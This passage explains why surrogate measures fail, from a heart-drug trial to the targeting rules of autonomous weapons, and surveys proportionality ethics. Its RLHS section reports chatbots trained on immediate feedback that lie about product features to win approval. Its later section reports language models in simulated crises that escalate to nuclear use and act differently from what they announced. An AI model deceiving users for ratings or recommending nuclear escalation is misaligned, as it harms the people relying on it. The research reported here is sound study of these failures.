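The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. After a heart attack, some patients have extra, irregular heartbeats. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The researchers selected patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave them the drug or a placebo. By the surrogate measure, the drugs worked for everyone in the comparison.

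The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
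| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but these deaths were more than two and a half times as common among patients who took them. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for those as warning signs would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers did not know why the drugs killed people.

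They found the harm because they had a placebo group and counted deaths. Without that group, each death would have looked like the ordinary result of a damaged heart.

Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had received treatment to reopen blocked arteries, which limits how far its result applies. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines then extended the warning to related drugs and other heart diseases without relevant data. By the same reasoning, if an army misread quiet in one war, that would not prove that quiet is a bad surrogate in every war. Someone would have to test it again for each weapon and setting.

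### The surrogate paradox

Even if strikes bring quiet on average, and quiet saves lives on average, strikes may not save lives. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that such inferences can fail, and named the problem the surrogate paradox.

In an invented example, each of 100 districts has 10 deaths a year when it isn't quiet. In 50 of them, strikes bring quiet only because people are afraid to leave home, and one more person per district dies because they can't reach a clinic. In another 20, a local truce lets aid trucks in and saves five lives per district, until strikes end the truce. In the remaining 30, strikes don't change whether the district is quiet, and quiet wouldn't change the number of deaths.

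| Number of districts | Deaths in each if quiet | Deaths in each if not quiet | Without strikes | With strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 10 | Not quiet | Quiet |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | Quiet | Not quiet |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | Not quiet | Not quiet |

Strikes raise the number of quiet districts from 20 to 50. Quiet also saves lives on average. There would be $550 + 100 + 300 = 950$ deaths if every district were quiet, compared with 1,000 if none were. But the strikes cause $50 \times 1 + 20 \times 5 = 150$ more deaths, because they bring quiet to 50 districts where it adds one death each and end it in 20 districts where it prevents five each.

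Before the strikes, the 20 quiet districts had 5 deaths each and the other 80 had 10 each. A designer who studied these records would conclude that each district that becomes quiet has 5 fewer deaths, and predict that making 30 more districts quiet would save 150 lives. In fact, 150 more people die. Prentice's condition fails here because a quiet district has 5 deaths if a truce made it quiet and 11 if strikes did.

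In this example, strikes affect deaths only through quiet, so quiet meets the "strong surrogate" criterion, which *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes and the statistician Steffen Lauritzen proposed. Even a measure that captures every route from a strike to a death can therefore mislead if strikes raise it in some places and lower it in others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction of a treatment's effect on the outcome can't be predicted from the directions of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome. They propose stricter conditions for a "consistent" surrogate.

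In the example, we could be sure that the strikes did no harm only if, in every district, strikes never ended a truce and quiet never caused deaths. If only the first were true, the strikes would still cause 50 deaths in the districts where quiet keeps people from the clinic. If only the second were true, they would still cause 100 deaths by ending truces. Nobody can check either condition district by district, since nobody sees the same district both with and without strikes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test because they involve only observed data, though an army would still have to collect the data.

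### Combining several early measures

A single measure such as quiet leaves out a lot, so an obvious improvement is to use several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a systematic way to do this with two sets of data. In an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and what happened soon afterward, but not the final outcome. In a separate set of older records, they know the early measures and the final outcome, but not who received the treatment. The surrogate index is the outcome that the older records would lead us to expect, given the early measures $s$ and the background facts $x$:

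$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\; X=x,\; \text{older records}].$$

The researchers compute this index for everyone in the experiment and compare its average between the treated and untreated groups. In the simplest version, they multiply the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the older records and add the results.

This could help with the convoy. Let $D$ be the number of deaths on the first day, and let $B$ be 1 if the pump is still broken a week later and 0 if not. Suppose older records show that a pump broken for a week leads to 4 deaths over the following year. The index is then

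$$\mu = D + 4B.$$

The strike scores $1 + 4 = 5$ and waiting scores 3. The designers learn that the strike was a mistake after a week instead of thirteen months. This requires a visit to the pump but not tracing the people who fall ill.

The method has worked well in a favourable setting. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training program that California had evaluated by experiment at four sites. They hid the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from early results there and records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Data on employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the actual effects over nine years. For average employment rates, the standard error was 35% smaller than it would have been with the nine-year data. But the four sites ran versions of the same program in the same state, so the records from the other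 three sites were about as relevant to Riverside as such records can be.

Business data give another encouraging result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing a policy by its raw revenue over one to six months, by contrast, did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. So the weights matter, as well as the measures. (At least some of the weights behind the hamlet scores in Vietnam were officers' guesses.)

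Bernard, Lee and Wang, in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, tested the surrogate index more broadly, on nine long-running trials in development economics. They compared each trial's real long-term effect with the index's estimate. The method seems to involve a trade-off, because its estimates vary less by chance but can be biased.

### Which assumptions fail in war

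Athey and colleagues need three assumptions, and war puts all of them in doubt.

Unconfoundedness means that, among people or places with the same recorded background, whether they received the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this, but the assumption fails when planners strike where they expect trouble. The method also requires that every kind of place had some chance of being struck and some chance of being spared. A weapon that always fires when its rule favours firing gives each kind of place a chance of either 0 or 1, so its rule violates this requirement. Choosing at random in close cases would fix the problem only for those cases.

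Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measures together. The condition is much more plausible when the measures include the state of the pump as well as the count of first-day deaths. But a strike can also close a clinic, scare off a repair crew or leave unexploded bombs in a field, and each unmeasured route from the strike to later deaths makes the index less accurate. Athey and colleagues note that they cannot detect a failure of surrogacy from their data, because no person in either dataset has both a known treatment and a known final outcome. A weapon's designers would be in the same position until the later deaths occurred.

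Comparability means the same early measurements are followed by the same outcomes in the experiment and in the older records. This is probably the hardest assumption to defend for a weapon, because the best records on water supplies come from places at peace. If engineers there normally repair a pump soon after the first week, a broken pump might lead to 0.5 deaths on average instead of 4. The strike on the convoy then scores $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and looks twice as good as waiting, even though the designers measured everything correctly.

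Athey and colleagues expect people to question surrogacy in any single study, so they suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This suits job training, where governments have run many trials. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) also builds indices from many past experiments, which digital platforms have. No army has a comparable collection of randomised strikes with deaths recorded for a year after each.

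Researchers are still trying to weaken the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) deals with hidden factors that might increase both fighting and death rates, such as the collapse of a local government. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, drop the surrogacy assumption and calculate a range for the long-term effect instead of a single number. A range reflects the uncertainty better, but it may not settle the decision. If the early measures could miss between 0 and 4 later deaths in the convoy case, the strike leads to between 1 and 5 deaths, while waiting leads to 3.

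### What optimisation adds

So far the early measure has only been used to judge strikes that someone else chose. A machine that learns from the measure also changes which strikes take place, favouring those that raise it most. The measure can then stop tracking lives saved, even if it tracked them in past data.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about $L$ different goods, and their true utility $U$ rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one good indefinitely requires giving up others. The machine's score counts only $J < L$ of the goods, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise that score as far as it can.

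The paper's example is a website that ranks posts and has four goods to balance, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same arithmetic can describe a machine that helps run an occupied city and is scored on quiet and seized weapons, but not on clean water or medical care. The starting values here are invented.

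| Stage | Quiet | Weapons seized | Clean water | Medical care | Machine's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

During the first half, the score and the true utility rise together, so anyone checking the records then would find the score an excellent surrogate. After that, each further gain in quiet takes more from water and medicine than it is worth. By the end, the score is the highest it has ever been, but the city is worse off than when the machine started.

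Under the theorem's conditions, this happens with any choice of $J$ goods, and the loss has no limit. For any level of utility $u$, however low, one state has the highest machine score among all achievable states with utility of at least $u$. Shifting a few resources in that state from an uncounted good to a counted one raises the score. The new state must have utility below $u$, because no state with utility of at least $u$ scores higher than the original. A machine that keeps raising its score will therefore eventually reach a point after which every state has utility below $u$.

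The argument depends on two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which guarantees that a highest-scoring state exists. Second, at least one uncounted good must be able to fall far enough. In the table, that good can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1. Deaths are also limited, but only by the size of the population.

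Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine optimises a fixed score indefinitely. An aircraft that makes one decision about one convoy doesn't do this. The theorem applies better to a targeting program that adjusts its rule after every strike for the length of a war. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the turning point comes, so a program that people switch off early enough might do only good.

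One of their remedies is for people to keep revising the score so that it always counts the goods that matter most at the time. They prove that this works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise. In the city, an official would have to notice at the midway point that the score should now count water. If the harm from bad water appears only after a year, the official has no reason to revise until then, so the machine would have to change very little in that year, and few armies would want a weapon that slow.

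### Rating actions by simulated outcomes

Researchers have since measured a surrogate failing when language models are trained on it. Developers often improve chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. But people usually give this feedback before they find out whether the advice was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this early feedback, and whether showing evaluators a simulated outcome first would help.

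Their main test was set in an online shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. Only the chatbot can see a table of each product's features, so the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

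Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, choosing what to buy and judging which of two conversations was better. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. In one version, the simulated customer judged the conversation right after it ended. In the other, the larger model first simulated the result of the purchase, so the customer knew whether the product had the required feature before judging.

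With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard method called PPO, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, so customers were typically very happy with the chatbot even though they had bought the wrong product. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18, and the chatbot said that no television met the 8K requirement.

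The researchers then tested versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after learning how the purchase turned out.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
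| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' early ratings were almost identical, so they could not show which chatbot was better. The ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but a clear one for the other, so whether the early rating worked as a surrogate depended on what the chatbot had been trained to do.

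Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source of the forecast. With immediate feedback, the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by lying. A separate simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model, utility still reached 0.12.

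Designers could apply the same idea to a weapon by simulating the year after each practice strike, including the pump and the people who drink from the river, and training the weapon on the simulated deaths. The weapon would then gain nothing by misleading the officer who reviews the strike, such as by reporting only first-day deaths. The training would also reward the weapon for sparing pumps, without requiring it to forecast disease in the seconds before it fires.

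But simulating the shop was easy because the table of features already included the result of a purchase, whereas no table lists how many people will die after a strike. Liang and colleagues also warn that one simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period. If the simulator leaves out pumps, the weapon will learn to ignore them, just as it would with a one-day observation window.

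Training against a simulator creates a further problem, because the simulator's forecast is also a surrogate. Suppose ten plans of attack would each lead to 4 deaths, and the simulator's estimates for them range from 2 to 6. A machine that minimises simulated deaths picks the plan with an estimate of 2, and 4 people die. The simulator could be right on average across the ten plans and still be wrong about the one the machine chose. To detect this error, designers would have to compare forecasts with actual deaths for the chosen plans alone, and some of those deaths would not occur until a year later.

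## Do choices that are each acceptable add up to an acceptable result?

A weapon that decides on each strike separately can do badly even if its forecasts are perfect. Suppose the aircraft knew exactly how many people every strike would kill, both on the day and years afterwards. One strike can still change how many people the next one kills, so a series of strikes that each save lives can save far fewer in total than a different series would have. The same problem arises across a campaign and when a government decides whether to field such weapons.

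### The best step and the best sequence

The town from the earlier example has four pumping stations and can manage with two. Losing a third station leads to 300 deaths. Over one month, three targets appear one after another, each beside a different working station, and striking a target also destroys the station next to it. Hitting the first target would save 5 lives, the second 5 and the third 200.

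If an aircraft strikes whenever a strike would save more people than it kills, it hits the first two targets, because the town can spare both stations. The third strike would then save 200 people but kill 300, so the aircraft doesn't strike, and it saves 10 people in total. If it had skipped either of the first two targets, it could have hit the third without killing anyone and saved 205.

Computer scientists call such a rule "greedy" because it takes the best immediate result and ignores how that choice affects later options. Winfield's rescue robot dithered for a similar reason, because its score left out the time each turn used up. The aircraft's score left out the spare station. Once one station has gone, the second spare is worth 200 lives, because without it the third strike does more harm than good. An aircraft that counted those 200 lives against the second strike would not make it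 for the sake of 5.

Value iteration works backward from the last step, so its scores include the spare station's later value, and choosing the action with the best score at every step gives the best sequence. But this requires knowing what may come later and how likely it is. If the third target had only a 2% chance of appearing, the spare station would be worth $0.02 \times 200 = 4$ lives, and the second strike would be the right choice.

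Greedy choice works without such help when the choices don't affect each other, as when every target is in a different town and the aircraft has plenty of missiles. It also works if the aircraft has four missiles and a known list of targets that take one missile each, since it can pick the four that save the most lives. It can fail when some targets take more missiles than others. If one target takes three missiles and saves 10 people, and two others take two each and save 7 each, the greedy aircraft saves 10 people when it could have saved 14.

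Each extra rescue boat on a flooded river usually saves fewer people than the one before. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that when benefits diminish this way and extra boats never do harm, placing a fixed number of boats one at a time, each where it adds the most benefit, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Each loss to a water system tends to do more damage than the last, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

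### Many proportionate attacks

The law applies the proportionality rule to one attack at a time. The philosopher Thomas Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that a second condition, necessity, compares an act's balance of benefits and harms with those of the alternatives. A commander can apply both tests to every attack without adding up the deaths from the campaign.

It may seem that the total must be acceptable if every part of it is. That would follow if harms and benefits simply added up. If attack $i$ causes $c_i$ deaths and its benefit is worth $b_i$ deaths, then

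$$c_i \le b_i \text{ for every } i \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i c_i \le \sum_i b_i.$$

But harms can grow faster than the number of attacks, as they do with the pumping stations, and commanders can count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a goal is worth at most 10 civilian deaths and requires destroying three bridges, and each strike kills 6 civilians. A commander who credits every strike with the whole goal approves all three, and 18 people die. Crediting each strike with a third of the goal would rule out all of them. Yet if two bridges are already down, one more strike would achieve the whole goal and kill 6 more people, so it is much less obvious that the commander should stop.

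### When attempts keep failing

Failed attempts raise the same difficulty. Suppose commanders judge that destroying a rocket launcher is worth at most 10 civilian deaths. They expect each attempt to succeed, but each one kills 4 civilians whether it succeeds or not. A rule that counts only future deaths permits every attempt, because 4 is less than 10. If the first four fail, it permits a fifth, which brings the total to 20. A fixed limit of 10 total deaths rules out a third attempt, even one that would succeed, because it would raise the total from 8 to 12.

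Jeff McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, calls the first rule the Prospective View and the second the Quota View. He was drawn to the Quota View but came to think it mistaken. His main example is a war whose just cause can justify the deaths of at most 1,000 innocent civilians and 1,000 soldiers on the just side. The war reaches both limits without achieving anything. Reliable evidence then shows that another 500 deaths of each kind would be enough to win, but the Quota View requires the just side to give up.

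McMahan's argument against giving up uses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In this example, killing two people to save the five would be acceptable, but killing three would not. The bystander pulls the switch, but it malfunctions unforeseeably and kills two people nearby. She repairs it in time to try again. Diverting the trolley would now bring her total to three deaths, but her choice is still between one death and five, and McMahan thinks it would be acceptable for her to pull the switch again. If a second bystander had repaired and pulled the switch, the two earlier deaths would surely not count against him, and McMahan sees no reason why it should matter which of them does it. Similarly, if a different country could enter the war and win with 500 deaths of each kind, its decision would not depend on how many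 people had died before it arrived.

McMahan grants that killing 1,500 civilians to win is disproportionate, judging the whole war in hindsight. But the war was already disproportionate once 1,000 civilians had died for nothing, and stopping would not change that.

One objection to the Prospective View is that it sets no limit on total losses, because the calculation after each failure ignores what has already been lost. McMahan replies that a government whose forecasts fail repeatedly is almost certainly incompetent or biased, not unlucky. Each failure should therefore reduce its trust in the next forecast, and it will soon have to stop. He accepts that there is no limit when the odds are known. If a penny has a 99.99% chance of saving a life, he thinks it is worth spending even after 10 billion failures have cost $100 million.

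### What the odds do to the two rules

The rocket launcher shows how much depends on those odds. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The forward-looking rule permits an attempt when $10q \ge 4$, so when $q$ is at least 0.4. If the attempts continue until one succeeds, the average number of attempts is $1/q$ and the average number of deaths is

$$\frac{4}{q}, \quad\text{which is at most 10 exactly when } q \ge 0.4.$$

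So when the odds are accurate and stay the same, this rule never permits a campaign that would take more than 10 lives on average. Individual campaigns can still go badly. The chance of needing a fifth attempt is $(1-q)^4$, or 1 in 10,000 at $q = 0.9$ and 1 in 16 at $q = 0.5$.

At $q = 0.5$, a machine following the forward-looking rule eventually destroys the launcher, with an average of 8 lives lost. Under the fixed budget, it destroys the launcher 75% of the time, with an average of 6 lives lost. If destroying the launcher is worth 10 lives, the average net benefit is 2 lives under the forward-looking rule and 1.5 under the fixed budget. A fixed budget is therefore a mistake for a machine that aims only for the best average result and has correct probability estimates.

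Now suppose the commanders aren't sure of the odds. They are 95% confident that their intelligence is good, in which case $q = 0.9$, and otherwise $q = 0.1$. Bayes's rule gives the following:

| Failures so far | Confidence in the intelligence | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Value of the next attempt, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 86% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 68% | 64% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 2.5 |

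After two failures, the expected benefit of another attempt is less than the 4 lives it would take, so the forward-looking rule also stops at 8 deaths. This calculation illustrates McMahan's reply, but it works only if the machine lowers its estimate of success after each failure. A program that ignores earlier attempts, as Arkin's governor does, would keep estimating the chance of success at 86% and never stop.

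The machine would also have to count forecast deaths against its budget when it fires. Suppose each attempt kills one person at once and three more over the following year. If the machine has a budget of 10 deaths and counts only those already recorded, it can make ten attempts in a month, and 40 people will die.

### Between a clean slate and a fixed budget

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Moral Sunk Costs*, thinks both rules go wrong even when the odds are known. In his main example, pulling a lever sends the trolley at random down one of two tracks. It either stops harmlessly or kills a person and loops back toward the five, with a new person in the victim's place. Lazar assumes that saving the five justifies at most one expected death.

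If one person has already died, the Quota View forbids another pull to save five people, even when the pull has a 99.9% chance of a harmless stop and puts only one more person at risk. Darrel Moellendorf, who defends a quota, suggests raising the original limit in such cases. Lazar answers that repeated bad luck could push the number of deaths past any plausible revised limit. When the chance of a harmless stop is 50%, the Prospective View permits pull after pull for as long as there are people to put on the loop. Lazar concedes that the expected number of deaths is finite, because long runs of failure are so unlikely, but he still thinks the view permits too much.

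His alternative, the Discount View, divides the reasons for saving the five into two kinds. The value of their future lives is the same even after ten failures, but what others owe them as equals weakens as more people die in attempts to save them. After the first attempt, they have had a fair chance. By the sixth pull, five people have died for them, and they have only five lives to give in return. Saving them is therefore worth less after each failure, but never less than some floor.

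For the rocket launcher, suppose the value after $n$ failures is $3 + 7 \times (1/2)^n$. The table shows the most deaths that each rule would allow in the next attempt if that attempt is almost certain to succeed.

| Failures so far | Deaths so far | Prospective View | Quota View | Discount View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 3.9 |
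| 4 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 3.4 |

On these numbers, the Discount View allows a third attempt, which brings the total to 12 deaths, but not a fourth. It would still allow a safer plan that would cause one death, which the Quota View would not. The numbers are invented. Lazar gives no discount rate and doubts that the discount is steep. Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, counts four camps in this debate, including these three.

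A programmer would have trouble deciding when to reset the count. Lazar ties the discount to the people the attempts are meant to save, so the count should restart when a different group is in danger. He also admits that anyone judging proportionality has to decide what makes up a single choice, and that a war divides into many overlapping projects. If every strike is a separate project, the count is always zero and the Discount View becomes the Prospective View. If the whole war is one project, mistakes in the first month can rule out rescues in the last month.

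Lazar adds that people should ask before they start whether they will really stop when the time comes. Many people treat past losses as a reason to carry on, and he thinks this weakness can be a reason not to start. McMahan gives some support to carrying on because of past losses. His Redemption Thesis holds that winning can partly redeem the deaths of those who died trying, although he thinks this matters little in practice. Programming the thesis into a weapon would be dangerous, because every failure would add a reason to fire again. A machine has an advantage over a general here, because its designers can leave that reason out.

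### Many machines, each with a small risk

So far one agent has made all the choices. Suppose instead that four aircraft approach the town with the four pumping stations. Each detects that all the stations are working, correctly forecasts that losing one would kill nobody, and strikes a different station. The town loses all four at once and 800 people die. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Four programs cannot apply that principle if each checks only its own strike.

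Small probabilities add up in the same way. If 1,000 aircraft each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a bystander, they will kill one on average, and the chance of at least one death is 63%. Ignoring harms below a set probability makes the problem worse. If 100 strikes each have a 30% chance of breaking a different pump, about 30 pumps will break, but under Greenwood's more-likely-than-not test the commander would count none of them.

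Shared software can also make mass deaths more likely. If the 1,000 aircraft make their errors independently, the chance of ten or more deaths is about 1 in 10 million. If they all run the same program and a single fault would make them all fail together, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. Both fleets average one death, so a machine that minimises expected deaths would be indifferent between them, but someone who wants to rule out massacres would prefer the fleet with independent errors.

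A shared count of deaths would help, but the aircraft need a radio link to keep it, and an enemy can jam the link. Giving each aircraft its own share of the budget removes the need for a link but leaves much of the budget unused. If five aircraft split a budget of 10 deaths, each may cause 2, so none of them can make an attempt that would kill 4 people, although the fleet as a whole could make two such attempts and stay within the budget.

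### Fewer wars or more?

The number of people that autonomous weapons kill depends on how often governments use them as well as on how accurate they are:

$$\text{deaths} = \text{wars} \times \text{attacks per war} \times \text{deaths per attack}.$$

If autonomous weapons halve the deaths per attack but are cheap enough to triple the number of attacks, total deaths rise by half. Fielding them could therefore be a bad decision even if every attack were an improvement on what soldiers would have done.

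In *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, the computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović argues that autonomous weapons would reduce the number of wars. He thinks both sides of the usual debate wrongly assume that the robots would be killing people. The research behind them is mostly public and states spy on one another, so he expects the major powers to acquire comparable robots. A war between two of those powers would then be fought by machines, with no soldiers present, and would achieve very little. A state without robots would be so obviously weaker than a state with them that it would be "nothing short of insane" to fight. It might be occupied, which Arandjelović calls undesirable, but he reasons that it would have lost the war anyway and would be spared the deaths in battle. He also expects strong states to refrain from such takeovers out of concern for their reputation.

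The argument is right that weapons can change whether people choose to fight. Its weakest step is the prediction about the weaker side. The Viet Cong kept fighting against a much stronger air force, and the bombing seems to have brought them recruits. It is also unclear why a war between robots would end when one side ran out of robots, since the winner's machines could then threaten the loser's cities. An objective of preserving life would also have to include deaths under the occupation, which Arandjelović's comparison leaves out.

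Heather Roff reaches the opposite conclusion, according to Phillips (2021) in *The Automation of Authority*. She argues that a state that plans to use autonomous weapons cannot fight a proportionate war, even in self-defence. The state has to include later rounds of fighting in its proportionality calculation, even though the calculation may look acceptable for one round. She expects the weapons to increase the enemy's animosity, which makes a settlement less likely, and to start an arms race that makes war easier to wage.

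Phillips is not persuaded. He points out that anything that makes a fight unequal, including better tactics or a good position, can cause resentment, and that most modern wars are already very unequal. Just war theory also permits war only as a last resort, so easier fighting would not lead a state that followed the theory to fight more often. Even if states ignored that condition, he expects the weapons' likely owners, large and stable democracies, to have enough oversight to limit abuses.

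The reply about resentment is reasonable, and the evidence on American drone strikes in Pakistan is too mixed to settle that point. The reply about oversight is weaker. If Arandjelović is right that the technology will spread through open research and espionage, democracies will not be its only owners. The last-resort condition is also a rule about what states ought to do, so it doesn't answer Roff's worry about what they will do.

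John Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, reports critics' fear that hostile states will keep armed machines waiting on both sides of a border, where a mistake could start a war. But he thinks the reasons states go to war are vastly more complicated than new technology, and that even a ban would probably not have a decisive effect.

Williams objects that the debate concentrates on two moments, the start of hostilities and the engagement of a target. He traces this focus to the just war tradition, which has separate rules for going to war and for fighting it. At both moments, autonomous weapons may act too fast for people to supervise them. The focus draws attention away from earlier questions, such as which missions suit these weapons and whether democracies should accept a military disadvantage to keep control of them. Williams adds that harm "extends in time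 and space", and mentions soldiers sent into danger to recover a broken machine or finish a job that commanders had wrongly expected it to do alone.

The rocket launcher example supports his complaint. The commanders decided to fight long before the first attempt, and each attempt passes the test for engaging a target. The important decision is whether to make a third attempt after two failures, and neither set of rules clearly assigns it to anyone.

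### Language models in simulated crises

Step-by-step escalation is one way individually acceptable choices could lead to disaster, and researchers have begun to test language models for it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the options leaders see.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of its games in which each model crossed each threshold.

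| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents. Gemini's only all-out war was deliberate. The models never used any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender. They de-escalated only by reducing the violence.

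GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A deadline works like a short horizon, since nothing that happens after the last turn can affect the score. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The percentages are also rough because there were only 21 games, and since no humans played, the results don't show that human leaders would have done better in the same game.

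*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses an even shorter horizon. The model makes one decision, in the tenth and final round of a crisis, after nine rounds that the researchers wrote in advance. Only its own side has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins the game, with no possibility of retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which is good evidence that the wording affects the answer. The results are poor evidence about real crises, though, because the game removes almost every reason not to launch.

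*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It has 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varies the framing and the country the model advises. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and most of these recommended threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

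All five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do next time, and an officer who asked a model the same question twice might get different advice. Jensen and colleagues also stress that the multiple-choice questions are not meant to reproduce how anyone uses these models.

Older experiments suggest something similar. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models tested escalated at the start of simulated conflicts, and a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated war between the United States and China. However, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that results from such agents do not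 directly generalise to how states behave.

Of the two main studies, Payne's followed whole crises but only a few of them, while Jensen and colleagues collected a huge number of answers but only to separate questions. In the answers Jensen and colleagues collected, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose not to escalate 58% of the time, more often than any other model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, 1.9% of the time. If every decision in a long crisis carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, it would be more likely than not to happen within 37 decisions. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, so the true risk could be much lower or much higher, and we can't tell which from answers to separate questions.

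## What should a machine do if the long-run effects cannot be known?

The number of deaths from a broken pump is hard to predict, but doctors and engineers understand how they happen. Every strike also has later effects that nobody can trace even in outline, and over centuries these may involve far more people than the broken pump does. Philosophers have argued since 1903 about whether an agent in this position can sensibly aim at the best outcome. An agent that only counts deaths still has some basis for choosing, at least in some cases, but one that treats causing a death as worse than allowing one seems to face a harder problem.

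### Why the effects of small acts grow

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore pointed out that people who judge an act by its near effects assume that its distant effects won't reverse the verdict. He tentatively suggested a reason for this assumption: after a while, an act leaves only minor changes spread over a wide area. J. J. C. Smart later wrote more confidently that remote effects die away like the furthest ripples on a pond.

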